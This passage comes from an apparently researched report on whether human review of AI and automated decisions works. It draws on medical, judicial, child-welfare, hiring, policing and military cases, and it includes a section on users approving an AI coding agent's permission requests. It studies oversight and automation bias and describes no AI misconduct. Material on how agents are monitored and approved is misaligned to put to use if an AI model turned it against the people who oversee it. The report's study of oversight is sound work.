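The losses were in tasks that involved making a decision, and most of the oversight that laws require is of decisions. Tasks that involved creating something, such as writing a text, showed more promising results, but only about a tenth of the results came from such tasks.

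To test whether human review makes an AI's decisions more accurate, the reviewed decisions should be compared with those of the AI alone. In that comparison, review often made the decisions less accurate. A bank deciding whether to give its loan officers an AI needs a different comparison, between officers who have one and officers who don't.

### Doctors and language models

Language models make this problem harder, because they can outperform the professionals who are supposed to check them. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo, Hom and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 50 American doctors diagnosed written cases, and half of them could also use GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, which wasn't a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

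Other doctors made more mistakes when some of a model's advice was wrong. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six cases each, with diagnostic advice from GPT-4o that they were free to ignore. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into the advice on three of the cases. These doctors averaged 73% accuracy, compared with 85% for those who saw only correct advice. If the whole difference came from the three flawed cases, accuracy on those cases was more than 20 percentage points lower.

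So one group of doctors gained little from good advice and another was misled by bad advice. These results are compatible, because doctors' main difficulty could be telling right advice from wrong. If so, it may be misleading to ask whether they trust AI too much or too little in general. Making them more sceptical would protect them from some wrong advice but also lead them to reject more right advice.

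When an AI is more accurate than its reviewer, a disagreement between them is also more likely to be the reviewer's mistake. Suppose a model diagnoses 95% of cases correctly, a doctor diagnoses 80% correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. The model will be right and the doctor wrong in 19% of cases, and the doctor will be right and the model wrong in 4%. When only one of them is right, it will be the model more than four times out of five. If the doctor overrules the model whenever they disagree, the final diagnoses will be no more accurate than her own, but if she always defers to it, her review won't catch any of its errors.

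The doctor therefore needs a reason to override the model beyond simply disagreeing with it. She might know that the patient stopped taking a drug last week, or notice that the model has misread a test result. A doctor who examines the patient will often have such information, but one who sees only the text that the model saw will have it much less often. The models in these two trials are also much weaker than those now available.

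### Remedies and their effects

The most direct remedy is to make people judge a case before they see the AI's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and two similar designs with 199 participants who chose healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to decide first, some had to wait for the AI's suggestion, and others saw it only if they asked. Taken together, these designs led people to follow wrong suggestions less often than when they saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, though they still followed some. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this most, so a company that asks its staff which interface they prefer may well pick a less safe one.

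The pretrial experiment offers weaker evidence on requiring people to judge first, because participants chose their own methods. Of the 156 who described their method to Green and Chen, 58 formed their own view before considering the score, and 79 started from the score. The two groups performed equally well, and the ten people who simply followed the score did best.

Explanations have been disappointing. Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. In the hiring experiment, the screen showed how the AI had graded each characteristic. In an example that Gaudeul and colleagues reproduce, one applicant gets two plus signs for being a man and the other gets two minus signs for being a woman. Professionals who saw such grades still followed the generic AI as readily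 as the fair one, even though the grades could reveal discrimination.

Confidence scores seem to affect trust more than accuracy. In an experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, people appropriately relied on the AI more when it was more confident, but their decisions didn't become more accurate. If an AI is unsure about the same cases that people find difficult, a low score leads them to rely on their own judgment when it is poor. The EDPS and Thomas Dratsch, who led the mammography experiment, both recommend confidence scores, though that experiment didn't test them. The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit to human-AI teams from either explanations or confidence scores.

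The case for training relies heavily on the West Point cadets, who scored nearly twice as high as the public on knowledge of AI and were more likely to check its confidence indicators. But the study didn't assign anyone to be trained, and the academy selects its cadets, so they may have differed from the public before they took any course. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the study, told Defense One that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now". The false advice still misled the doctors in Pakistan, who had completed 20 hours of training in AI.

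The content of training may matter more than its length. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had students supervise a simulated industrial process with software that diagnosed faults. Students who had seen the software fail during training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only been told that it could fail, although they still didn't check everything. The radiologists' ten practice images, by contrast, all came with correct suggestions. A vendor who demonstrates a product only on cases it gets right may teach users not to check.

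Organisations can also plant errors during ordinary work. Some airports insert images of fictional weapons into the scanner's display, which makes targets less rare and shows managers who is missing them. Wolfe and colleagues later found that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback helped people find rare targets afterwards. A benefits agency could similarly add files with known mistakes to an official's caseload and measure what share of the wrong recommendations she corrects. The agency would have to make sure that no planted file affected a real claimant. Experiments have tested this approach much more on searches for objects than on written decisions.

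None of these remedies seems to make people good judges of an AI's reliability. *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019) compared several ways of presenting a risk score for pretrial release and for lending. Some presentations improved people's predictions, but with every one, participants failed to judge the score's accuracy, didn't rely on it more when it performed better, and showed bias in how they used it.

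### What laboratory tasks cannot show

Many participants in these studies are amateurs, and their choices don't affect anyone. *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (2021) warns that people recruited online don't represent experts, and that they only make predictions, while experts have to make decisions. A judge has to consider the probability that a defendant will miss court, but also that jailing him could make him lose his job or home. If a risk score makes her predictions more accurate but also leads her to give risk more weight, her decisions may not improve.

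It is hard to know which way the lack of consequences distorts the results. A radiologist who could miss a real patient's cancer may look harder than she would in a study, but she may also be tired and have another hundred images to read. The participants in *Disparate Interactions* took a median of 12 minutes, which is too short to lose a skill or get bored with a system, and they had no manager discouraging them from overriding it.

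The frequency of errors is also artificial. Researchers include many wrong suggestions because they would otherwise need thousands of cases to measure how often people catch them. If people grow suspicious of an AI that is wrong 30% of the time, a laboratory study could overestimate how many errors they catch in practice. The rare-target effect also suggests an overestimate. But the mammography study could underestimate it, because its AI made mistakes only after a perfect start, and a radiologist who had seen a real system make mistakes for months might know its weak points better.

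Laboratory tasks also usually give the reviewer no more information than the AI has. A recruiter in the Joint Research Centre's experiment couldn't call an applicant's former employer, and a participant in the pretrial experiment couldn't question the defendant. But one bank worker interviewed by Gaudeul and colleagues said that staff could depart from an AI's suggestion if they had spoken to the customer and had a good justification. The experiments are therefore much more informative about reviewers who see only a score and a file than about those who can gather information themselves.

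A study of how people respond to wrong suggestions can't show whether a hospital should use an AI tool, because the tool might cause radiologists to miss some cancers but help them find a larger number of others. To measure the net effect, researchers have to count the cancers found with and without the tool among ordinary patients, as a breast-screening trial in routine care has done.

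## Field trials and records of systems in use

Field trials and operating records cover decisions about real defendants, patients and job seekers, but researchers cannot always tell which decisions were right. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, for example, no one finds out whether he would have come back to court. The value of these studies therefore depends on what they compare the reviewed decisions with and which harms the data omit.

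### Judges with and without a risk score

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judicial officer decides soon after an arrest whether someone can go home on a signed promise to return or must first deposit cash bail. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, researchers from Harvard's Access to Justice Lab randomly split these hearings in half. In one half, the judicial officer and the lawyers received the Public Safety Assessment and an accompanying bail recommendation; in the other, they received neither. The assessment uses age, current charge and criminal history to score the risk that a person will miss court or commit a new crime.

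The scores had a modest effect on decisions. Among people with a score of five out of six for new crime, the share who could go home without paying fell from 58% to 45%. But *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) found no improvement in outcomes. New criminal activity followed 28% of the hearings with scores and 27% of those without. Violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail and racial fairness didn't change significantly either.

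Danser and colleagues tentatively suggest two explanations. The scores may have been poor at separating risky people from safe ones. Bail may also have made little difference, as they estimate that it would change the behaviour of only about 5% of the people arrested. If so, even perfect advice or a perfect reviewer could hardly have reduced crime.

The trial also tested whether the score made the judge's decisions more accurate. This is hard to measure because nobody knows how the people held on bail would have behaved if released, but randomisation solves part of the problem. Suppose each half of the trial contains 1,000 people, and the judge releases 600 who stay out of trouble in one half and 620 in the other. Because people were assigned at random, both halves should contain about the same number who would behave well if released. The judge must therefore have wrongly demanded bail from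 about 20 fewer people in the second half. Researchers can count wrongful releases directly.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, applied this method to interim data on 1,891 cases. The judge's decision differed from the software's recommendation in 30% of cases when the judge hadn't seen it and in 24.5% when the judge had, but the error rate didn't change significantly. The software never decided a case alone, so the researchers could only calculate a range for how well it would have done, but they could tell that it would have made more mistakes than the judge about who would miss court or commit a violent crime, mostly by demanding bail from people who would have done neither.

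Green and Chen found the opposite in their online experiment, where the score alone did better than the participants. One possible reason for the difference is that a judge at a hearing learns things that aren't in the score. Another is that some of the judge's advantage may come from leniency rather than insight. The software recommended cash bail in over a third of cases, while the judge, deciding without it, imposed bail in a quarter. The main comparison counts a needless demand for bail and a mistaken release as equally bad, and only 5% of cases led to new violent crime. By that measure, someone who released everybody would look very accurate about violence.

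The trial's measures also leave out some harm. They include days in jail, but not whether someone lost a job or a home while there, and they can't include undetected crimes. The first analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found tentative signs that the score made the judge more lenient towards women regardless of their risk, and stricter towards men with high scores. The summary of the final results covers race but gives no figure for gender.

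Dane County's result seems fairly typical. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in courts, concludes that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

### One reader or two in Swedish breast screening

Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Sweden's screening programme. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could help decide which mammograms need two readers. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to the usual double reading or to the AI-supported procedure.

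In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe software that gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a 10. The radiologists saw the score. For scores of 8 to 10, they first read the images unmarked and could then see marks on suspicious areas. Before each session, a radiologist rolled a die to decide which group's images to read.

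| | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The figures on workload and cancers found at screening come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025). The trial's main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening or within two years. These cancers matter because they tend to be more aggressive and because screening may have missed them. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval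 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without.

The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new procedure if it led to at most 20% more interval cancers. The result narrowly met that test, as it is compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. There were 11 fewer interval cancers with the new procedure, a difference that could easily be chance, though Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "Fewer missed cancer cases". The trial showed that radiologists could do 44% fewer readings and find more cancers at screening, without an unacceptable rise in interval cancers.

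It is less clear how much the women gained from having those extra cancers found. Screening with AI found 76 more, but only 11 fewer cancers were diagnosed in the following interval, so most of the 76 probably wouldn't have come to light within two years. Some would have become dangerous later, and finding them early may have saved lives. Others might never have caused harm, in which case the women had treatment they didn't need. The trial doesn't record which cancers were which, and its published outcomes don't include deaths.

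MASAI compared two ways of dividing up the work of reading mammograms. A radiologist read every image in both groups, and the control group used no AI. In the other group, the software determined whether one or two radiologists read each examination, and in 92% of examinations its score and marks replaced the second reader. Radiologists still decided whether to call a woman back. Because the AI did not decide alone in either group, the trial didn't test whether human oversight of AI works, though it is sometimes cited as evidence of that.

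One part of the trial comes close to testing overrides. The hospital told its radiologists to recall every woman in the top 1% of risk unless the AI was obviously wrong. In an analysis of the first 80,000 women, the software put 490 examinations in this category. The radiologists recalled only 189 of these women, of whom 136 had cancer. Had they recalled the other 301, total recalls would have risen by more than a third. Lång and colleagues credit the radiologists' final say with keeping false alarms down. But follow-up hadn't finished at the time of the analysis, so they couldn't yet say whether any of the 301 women had a cancer that the radiologists had dismissed.

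Lång and colleagues also wanted to "take advantage of the bias introduced by AI", whereas EU law treats automation bias as a danger to guard against. They expected a radiologist who knew that an image was low-risk to raise fewer false alarms, and one who knew it was high-risk to look harder. This makes sense if the scores are good, and here they were. Among examinations with scores of 1 to 7, there was one cancer for roughly every 5,000 images. The drawback is that a radiologist is unlikely to notice a cancer in that group because cancers are so rare there, just as baggage screeners miss rare weapons.

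All the readings took place at one unit, where 16 mostly experienced radiologists used one AI system. Lång and colleagues warn that staff could come to rely on the AI too much over time. Many Swedish regions have started using the method, according to Lund University, so their records may eventually show whether this happens.

### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

Among systems in use, the best evidence for human oversight comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff at the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county began showing them a score from 1 to 20 that predicts whether a child will be taken into care or be the subject of another report. If the predicted risk of being taken into care was high enough, the software flagged the case for mandatory investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's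 approval to close it.

For more than a year, the software calculated some inputs wrongly, often entering a zero where a family had a history with public services, so some scores were too low and others too high. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and checked how hotline staff had responded to the wrong ones. The fault gave them a rare chance to study this, because no ethics board would let researchers mislead staff on purpose.

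Staff decided against investigating 34% of the cases that the software flagged, and 43% of those it flagged by mistake. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, and about 30% of the rest. Those investigations seem to have been worthwhile, because social workers later offered services in more than half of the underestimated cases, compared with 15% of the others in that range. Staff were about equally likely to investigate cases that the software should have flagged whatever score it displayed, even when that score was more than 12 points too low.

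The staff made some use of the tool. After its launch, they investigated 71% of the highest-risk cases, up from 58%, while the share of all cases they investigated stayed at around 45%.

De-Arteaga and colleagues point to several likely reasons for the staff's success. The staff had heard the call, could see the correct history in the family's records, and had learned the job before the software existed. The tool also showed only a score. If it had displayed its inputs, staff might have spotted the fault, or might have trusted the summary and stopped checking the original records. Future recruits who have always had a score may do less well.

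Staff overrode mistaken flags only about 1.3 times as often as flags in general. For overrides to reduce the number of errors in a fairly accurate system, that ratio would have to be far higher. However, some overrides of correctly calculated flags were presumably also right, because a correct calculation doesn't prove that a family needs investigating. The caller may have explained something the database doesn't contain.

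The comparison is also between the displayed score and the one the same model would have produced with correct data. It therefore shows that people can catch faulty inputs, but not that they can tell when a correctly calculated prediction is wrong, which is harder because nobody knows the child's future. The data also largely omit harm to children whose cases staff closed, unless someone reported the child again, and the distress of families who were investigated needlessly.

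*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a later study of the same hotline by Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, compared four years of staff decisions with what the algorithm would have decided alone. The investigation rate for Black children would have been 20 percentage points higher than for white children under the algorithm, compared with 9 points higher under the staff's decisions. In interviews, staff said they looked at the whole situation and adjusted for what the score left out.

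The comparison is a simulation, because the county never let the algorithm decide alone and didn't design it to. A smaller gap also isn't necessarily more accurate, since if the true need for investigation differed between the groups, closing the gap entirely would mean missing some children in danger. But the higher scores for Black families partly reflect how often they had dealt with public agencies, which is a poor measure of danger to a child. The staff's discretion therefore probably made the system fairer than the algorithm alone would have been, and almost certainly didn't make it less fair.

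### Uneven overrides in Kentucky

Kentucky's judges had similar freedom to depart from a risk score but used it differently. In June 2011, the state began recommending that they release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. If judges had always followed this recommendation, the release rate for these defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points, but it rose by four, from 63% to 67%, according to the American Constitution Society (2018).

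Judges also overrode the recommendations unevenly. In a 2019 working paper, *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, the economist Alex Albright found that the gap in detention between Black and white defendants grew after the change. De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise two reasons. Judges in counties with more white residents followed the lenient recommendations more often, so white defendants benefited more. Individual judges also overrode a low or moderate score more often when the defendant was Black.

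Albright compares decisions before and after the reform, so the study can't perfectly separate the effect of the recommendations from everything else that changed in 2011. As in Dane County, the data also can't show how many of the people judges detained against the recommendation would have behaved well if released, and those are the people the overrides may have harmed.

Albright's later research helps to explain why judges respond as they do. Kentucky had used risk scores since 1976, so the 2011 reform added a recommendation to a prediction that judges already had. According to the Minneapolis Fed's account of her work, this let her separate the effects of the two. Judges became more lenient towards the lower-risk defendants the recommendation covered, even though it gave them no new information about those defendants, so they cared about more than the prediction. Albright argues that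 the recommendation protected them, because if a released defendant commits a violent crime, a judge who followed official advice has an excuse that a judge who overrode it lacks.

Incentives may also explain much of the difference between the two places. A judge who detains a harmless defendant will probably never learn of the mistake, while a mistaken release can make the news. Hotline staff can learn of both kinds of mistake, since a social worker visits the families they refer and a neglected child may be reported again. Allegheny staff also needed a supervisor's approval for the riskiest overrides. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on only two cases, and the two systems differ in many other ways.

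### Recruiters at a Danish job portal

Recruiters' discretion seems to have reduced gender disparities at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Its recruiters find candidates for employers in a database of over 180,000 CVs. Since 2023, they have seen a list of 100 AI-recommended candidates before searching. They can work through the list and then search for more, or skip it and only search.

In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies over 27 months. They measured fairness by dividing the contact rate for women in the database by the rate for men, so 1 means parity. If Jobindex had automatically contacted the AI's top candidates, the ratio would have been 0.70. It was 0.81 for recruiters who didn't use the AI's list and 0.85 for those who did. Kaya and Bogers conclude that people and AI together were fairer than either alone.

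The last step of that argument is doubtful. Recruiters chose when to use the list, partly based on the industry and how hard the vacancy looked, so the two sets of vacancies differ. The AI's results also suggest this, since its top candidates had a ratio of 0.71 for the vacancies where recruiters used the list, which implies roughly 0.68 for the others. That gap could account for most of the recruiters' improvement from 0.81 to 0.85. The paper's text also gives the improvement as 0.063, but its averages differ by only 0.041.

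Another comparison in the study is more convincing because it covers the same vacancies. When recruiters picked candidates from the AI's list, their choices had a ratio of 0.79, compared with 0.71 for the candidates the AI had ranked highest, so human selection made the list more even. It isn't obvious how, since Jobindex hides names, photos and gender from recruiters. They may have given less weight than the AI to CV details that are more common among men.

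This is a better result than in the Joint Research Centre's experiment, where a biased AI shifted professionals' choices towards men. The Danish recruiters looked at more information and examined about 24 CVs closely per vacancy, and their selections became more even at each stage from viewing to contacting. Women still remained underrepresented in 85% of job categories. The contact ratio is also only an indirect measure of fairness, because it doesn't adjust for whether candidates were qualified. Jobindex doesn't know whom the employers hired, so its data can't show any discrimination after the first contact. Mesut Kaya, the first author, works for Jobindex.

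### Endoscopists without their AI

People who oversee AI may get worse at the task it helps with after months of using it, as Bainbridge predicted for factory operators. A Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) tested this on 19 experienced endoscopists, doctors who search the colon for growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four centres introduced software that highlights these growths on screen during an examination, but the doctors still examined some patients without it.

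The study compared 1,443 colonoscopies performed without AI assistance, some before AI was introduced and some after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that doctors found at least one adenoma, a type of growth, in 28.4% of patients beforehand and 22.4% afterwards.

The comparison is with the same centres a few months earlier, so anything else that changed could also have contributed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, urges caution for this reason in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). Workload is an obvious candidate, because the centres performed 795 examinations in the earlier period and 1,382 in the later one, and tired doctors may find fewer growths whether or not they have used AI.

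A Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was taken away. They measured the share of patients in whom the endoscopists found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
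|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After the AI was removed, neither group was significantly better or worse than at the start. Six of the 13 individuals got worse, five improved and two stayed about the same.

Pedersen and colleagues think both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients, so they may have got used to waiting for it to highlight something. The Norwegian doctors no longer had it and knew they had to look for themselves. If this is correct, the Polish doctors had lost a habit of attention more than a skill, and could recover it. That would be good news for a hospital that lost its AI permanently, but it is less reassuring for human oversight, because an overseer has to notice the AI's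 mistakes while working with it every day.

Neither study can show how many patients later developed cancer from a growth that their doctor missed. The Norwegian trial may also have been too small to detect a modest change, because three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

### Live face recognition in London

The most detailed public record of how well British officers review live face-recognition alerts is a 2019 report by Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex, who observed the Metropolitan Police's early trials and analysed 42 alerts.

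Officers rejected 16 of the 42 alerts as not credible. They tried to stop the other 26 people, lost four of them in the crowd, and checked the identity of 22. Only eight were the person on the watchlist, and the other 14, nearly two-thirds of those checked, were not. If all 16 rejections were right, officers caught about half of the false alerts and spared some people a needless stop.

The software has since improved greatly. In its September 2025 annual report, the Metropolitan Police counted ten false alerts in a year when its cameras scanned more than three million faces and contributed to 962 arrests. Assuming that each arrest followed a correct alert, at most about 1% of alerts were false. This figure counts alerts before officers review them, so the improvement comes from the software and its settings, not from better human checks. Because false alerts are now so rare, reviewing officers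 get little practice at recognising them. Eight of the ten people falsely flagged were Black. Ten cases are too few to calculate a reliable rate for any group, but the pattern is a reason to publish the figures by ethnicity every year.

Neither record has a comparison group, such as similar streets where officers worked from printed photographs, so the number of arrests doesn't show how many wanted people the police would have found anyway. The figures also leave out wanted people who walked past without triggering an alert, and anyone who stayed away from a protest or a clinic because of the cameras.

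### Approving an AI agent's requests

There is more public data on how people approve AI agents' actions in ordinary software development than in security work. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can ask its user for permission before editing a file or running a command. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of these requests.

Experienced users often stop approving an AI agent's actions one by one. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. This means at least some of them had moved from approving each action (being "in the loop") to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed (being "on the loop").

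An approval rate, like a count of overrides, is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the requests were harmful. A rate of 93% could reflect rubber-stamping, but it would be too low if 99% of the requests were harmless. Anthropic's figures don't measure the damage that approved actions caused or refusals prevented, and they include no comparison group of similar projects in which the agent never asked for approval. People may discover a deleted file or a leaked password weeks later and not connect it to a request that someone quickly approved. A company could learn more by occasionally planting harmful requests that can't run and counting how many its staff approve.

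## Investigations of accidents and wrongful decisions

After a serious failure, investigators can sometimes establish facts that operating records leave out, such as what the person checking the system saw, how long she had, and whether she could have stopped it. Several of the systems below were ordinary software, not AI, but the people checking them were in much the same position as people who check AI systems.

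### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. The building had once belonged to the neighbouring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. It was separated from the base between 2013 and 2016, according to *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis published by Just Security. The visible changes included a fence, three public entrances and a sports field painted on the asphalt. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that a play area appeared on Google Earth as early as 2017.

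In March, a preliminary US military inquiry found that the United States was responsible and had made a targeting mistake, according to a New York Times report that Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) summarises. Officers at Central Command, which runs US operations in the region, had created the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. Most of the other details come from unnamed officials and outside investigators.

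Several people could have taken the school off the target list, including the officers who developed the target, the military lawyers and the commander who approved it, but they apparently relied on the same outdated label. Just Security points out that a legal review based on that label couldn't have exposed the mistake. A US official told the Associated Press that the target developers didn't know the building was a school, although an analyst had identified it as one up to seven years earlier (Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026)). The analyst had recorded the change in a tool that didn't connect to the official target database, according to a Los Angeles Times report relayed in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database.

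Intelligence officers should check old target data against newer imagery, according to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* says the target software contained warnings to do so. Sources told Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that senior commanders bypassed such warnings for "expediency" as they rushed to provide targets for the start of the war. Their account is compatible with the Associated Press's, because commanders could have known that their data were old without knowing that this building was a school.

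It isn't clear how long anyone spent on the target. Reviewers normally recheck targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, but nobody has confirmed that they did so here. The building had been a school for about a decade, so there had been plenty of time to correct the record. There may have been much less time to check each target once the war was about to start. US forces hit over 3,000 targets in the first days, according to a Wall Street Journal figure cited by The Decoder, and spending ten minutes on each would have taken over 500 hours.

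Accounts of AI's part in the Iran school strike differ. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed human analysts, not AI, saying the analysts had missed changes in satellite images and publicly available information about the school. In October, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg investigation that gave software a larger role. People involved in the internal review told Bloomberg that the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's targeting software, had included the site among its recommended targets, and that some Central Command personnel trusted its recommendations too much.

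Both accounts could be true. People failed to maintain the database, and Maven may then have turned their mistake into a recommendation that looked recently checked. It remains unknown whether Maven showed its users the age of the data, or whether officers would have selected the school without Maven. Reports conflict about Claude, which works inside Maven. The Decoder reports that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while the Oman Observer says it doesn't directly create targets. Neither report establishes that Claude suggested the school. David Petraeus, a retired general, believes a human made the final decision. He is probably right, but that doesn't show whether the person examined the recommendation or just accepted it.

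A UN fact-finding mission gave another account in September. It concluded that the US had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, and had failed to verify it adequately (AsiaOne, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, 2026). The mission considered this reckless, not merely negligent, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. A State Department official said the administration didn't find the report credible (Yeung, *Deadly US strike on Iran school may have been a war crime*, 2026).

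Published death tolls range from 156 to 182. The firmest minimum comes from the research group Airwars, which has identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children, and puts the total between 157 and 168. Yeung cites Iranian officials for a toll of at least 156, including 120 children. Amnesty International gives a total of 168, while Iranian authorities told the New York Times that at least 175 people died. Cohen cites Iranian state media for the deaths of 168 children and 14 adults. Some of the confusion may arise because 168 is reported both as the total and as the number of children.

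The Pentagon still hadn't published its findings by 23 October. Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). An automated comparison with public maps might well have flagged the school, but this would have helped only if commanders had heeded the flag, and they had reportedly bypassed other warnings. The senior review in Directive 3000.09 wouldn't have helped, because it doesn't cover targets that people formally select.

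### A minute to identify an aircraft

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both of its crew. The Patriot's software had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radar, and the jet appeared to be heading for the battery. According to the British board of inquiry, the operators had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They could have held fire, but believed that they were the target.

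The crew also had little independent information about the wider airspace, because the battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The board found that their training had focused on recognising generic threats rather than on spotting false alarms.

On 2 April, another Patriot unit killed Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18, after the system falsely detected a ballistic missile. Crews had begun keeping their launchers on standby after the loss of the Tornado. In *Army of None* (2018), the defence analyst Paul Scharre recounts that an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready but did not order anyone to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. Keeping launchers on standby was a safeguard that depended on the officer understanding which mode the system was in.

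The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005 and reported that the system was largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust its software. It also noted that allied aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties near as many as 60 Patriot units, so even a very rare error was likely to happen eventually. Telling crews to be more sceptical could also have led to deaths, because Iraq was firing real missiles.

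### Lavender and the twenty-second check

In April 2024, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew news site Local Call published an investigation by Yuval Abraham into Lavender, an Israeli system. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that the system had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. They said the army checked a sample by hand, found the system about 90% accurate, and then let officers treat its output almost as an order.

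According to these sources, the intelligence officer who carried out the human check often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. One source said he had added nothing as a human except a "stamp of approval".

If the 90% figure held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Checking that a target was male would catch very few of these errors, since a male police officer or aid worker wrongly marked as a fighter would pass. The reviewing officer could formally reject a name, but he didn't look at the evidence that might have given him a reason to.

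The Israeli army denies using an AI system to identify militants or predict who is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must independently verify that each target is permitted under international law and the army's own rules. Abraham's sources are anonymous, and outsiders can't inspect the army's records. Both sides accept that the tool exists and that a person approves each target, so the phrase "human in the loop" fits both accounts. They disagree about whether the tool identifies suspected militants and how much checking the analyst does.

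### The arrest of Robert Williams

Detroit's police had about ten months to check the face-recognition match that led them to arrest Robert Williams, the man whose lawsuit later produced the city's strict rules. A thief had taken about $3,800 worth of watches from a shop in October 2018. The arrest followed from a series of human decisions:

- **The examiner.** In March 2019, a Michigan State Police examiner searched for the thief's face using a dim still from the security video. Williams's expired driving-licence photo came ninth on the candidate list. The examiner picked him out, and sent a report that called the match an investigative lead and said it wasn't grounds for arrest.
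- **The witness.** Detectives put the same photo in a line-up of six and showed it to a security contractor. She chose Williams, but she had never seen the thief, only the video.
- **The warrant.** A magistrate approved the arrest. According to Williams's lawsuit, the police application didn't disclose that the witness hadn't been in the shop.
- **The detectives.** Police arrested Williams outside his home in January 2020 and held him for about 30 hours. By his account, he held the still next to his face during questioning, and a detective remarked that the computer must have got it wrong.

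Each of these people could have stopped the case or asked for more evidence. The witness's choice was based on the same poor video as the examiner's, so it was not the independent confirmation it appeared to be. Nobody asked Williams where he had been during the theft. He was driving home from work, and had posted a video from his car.

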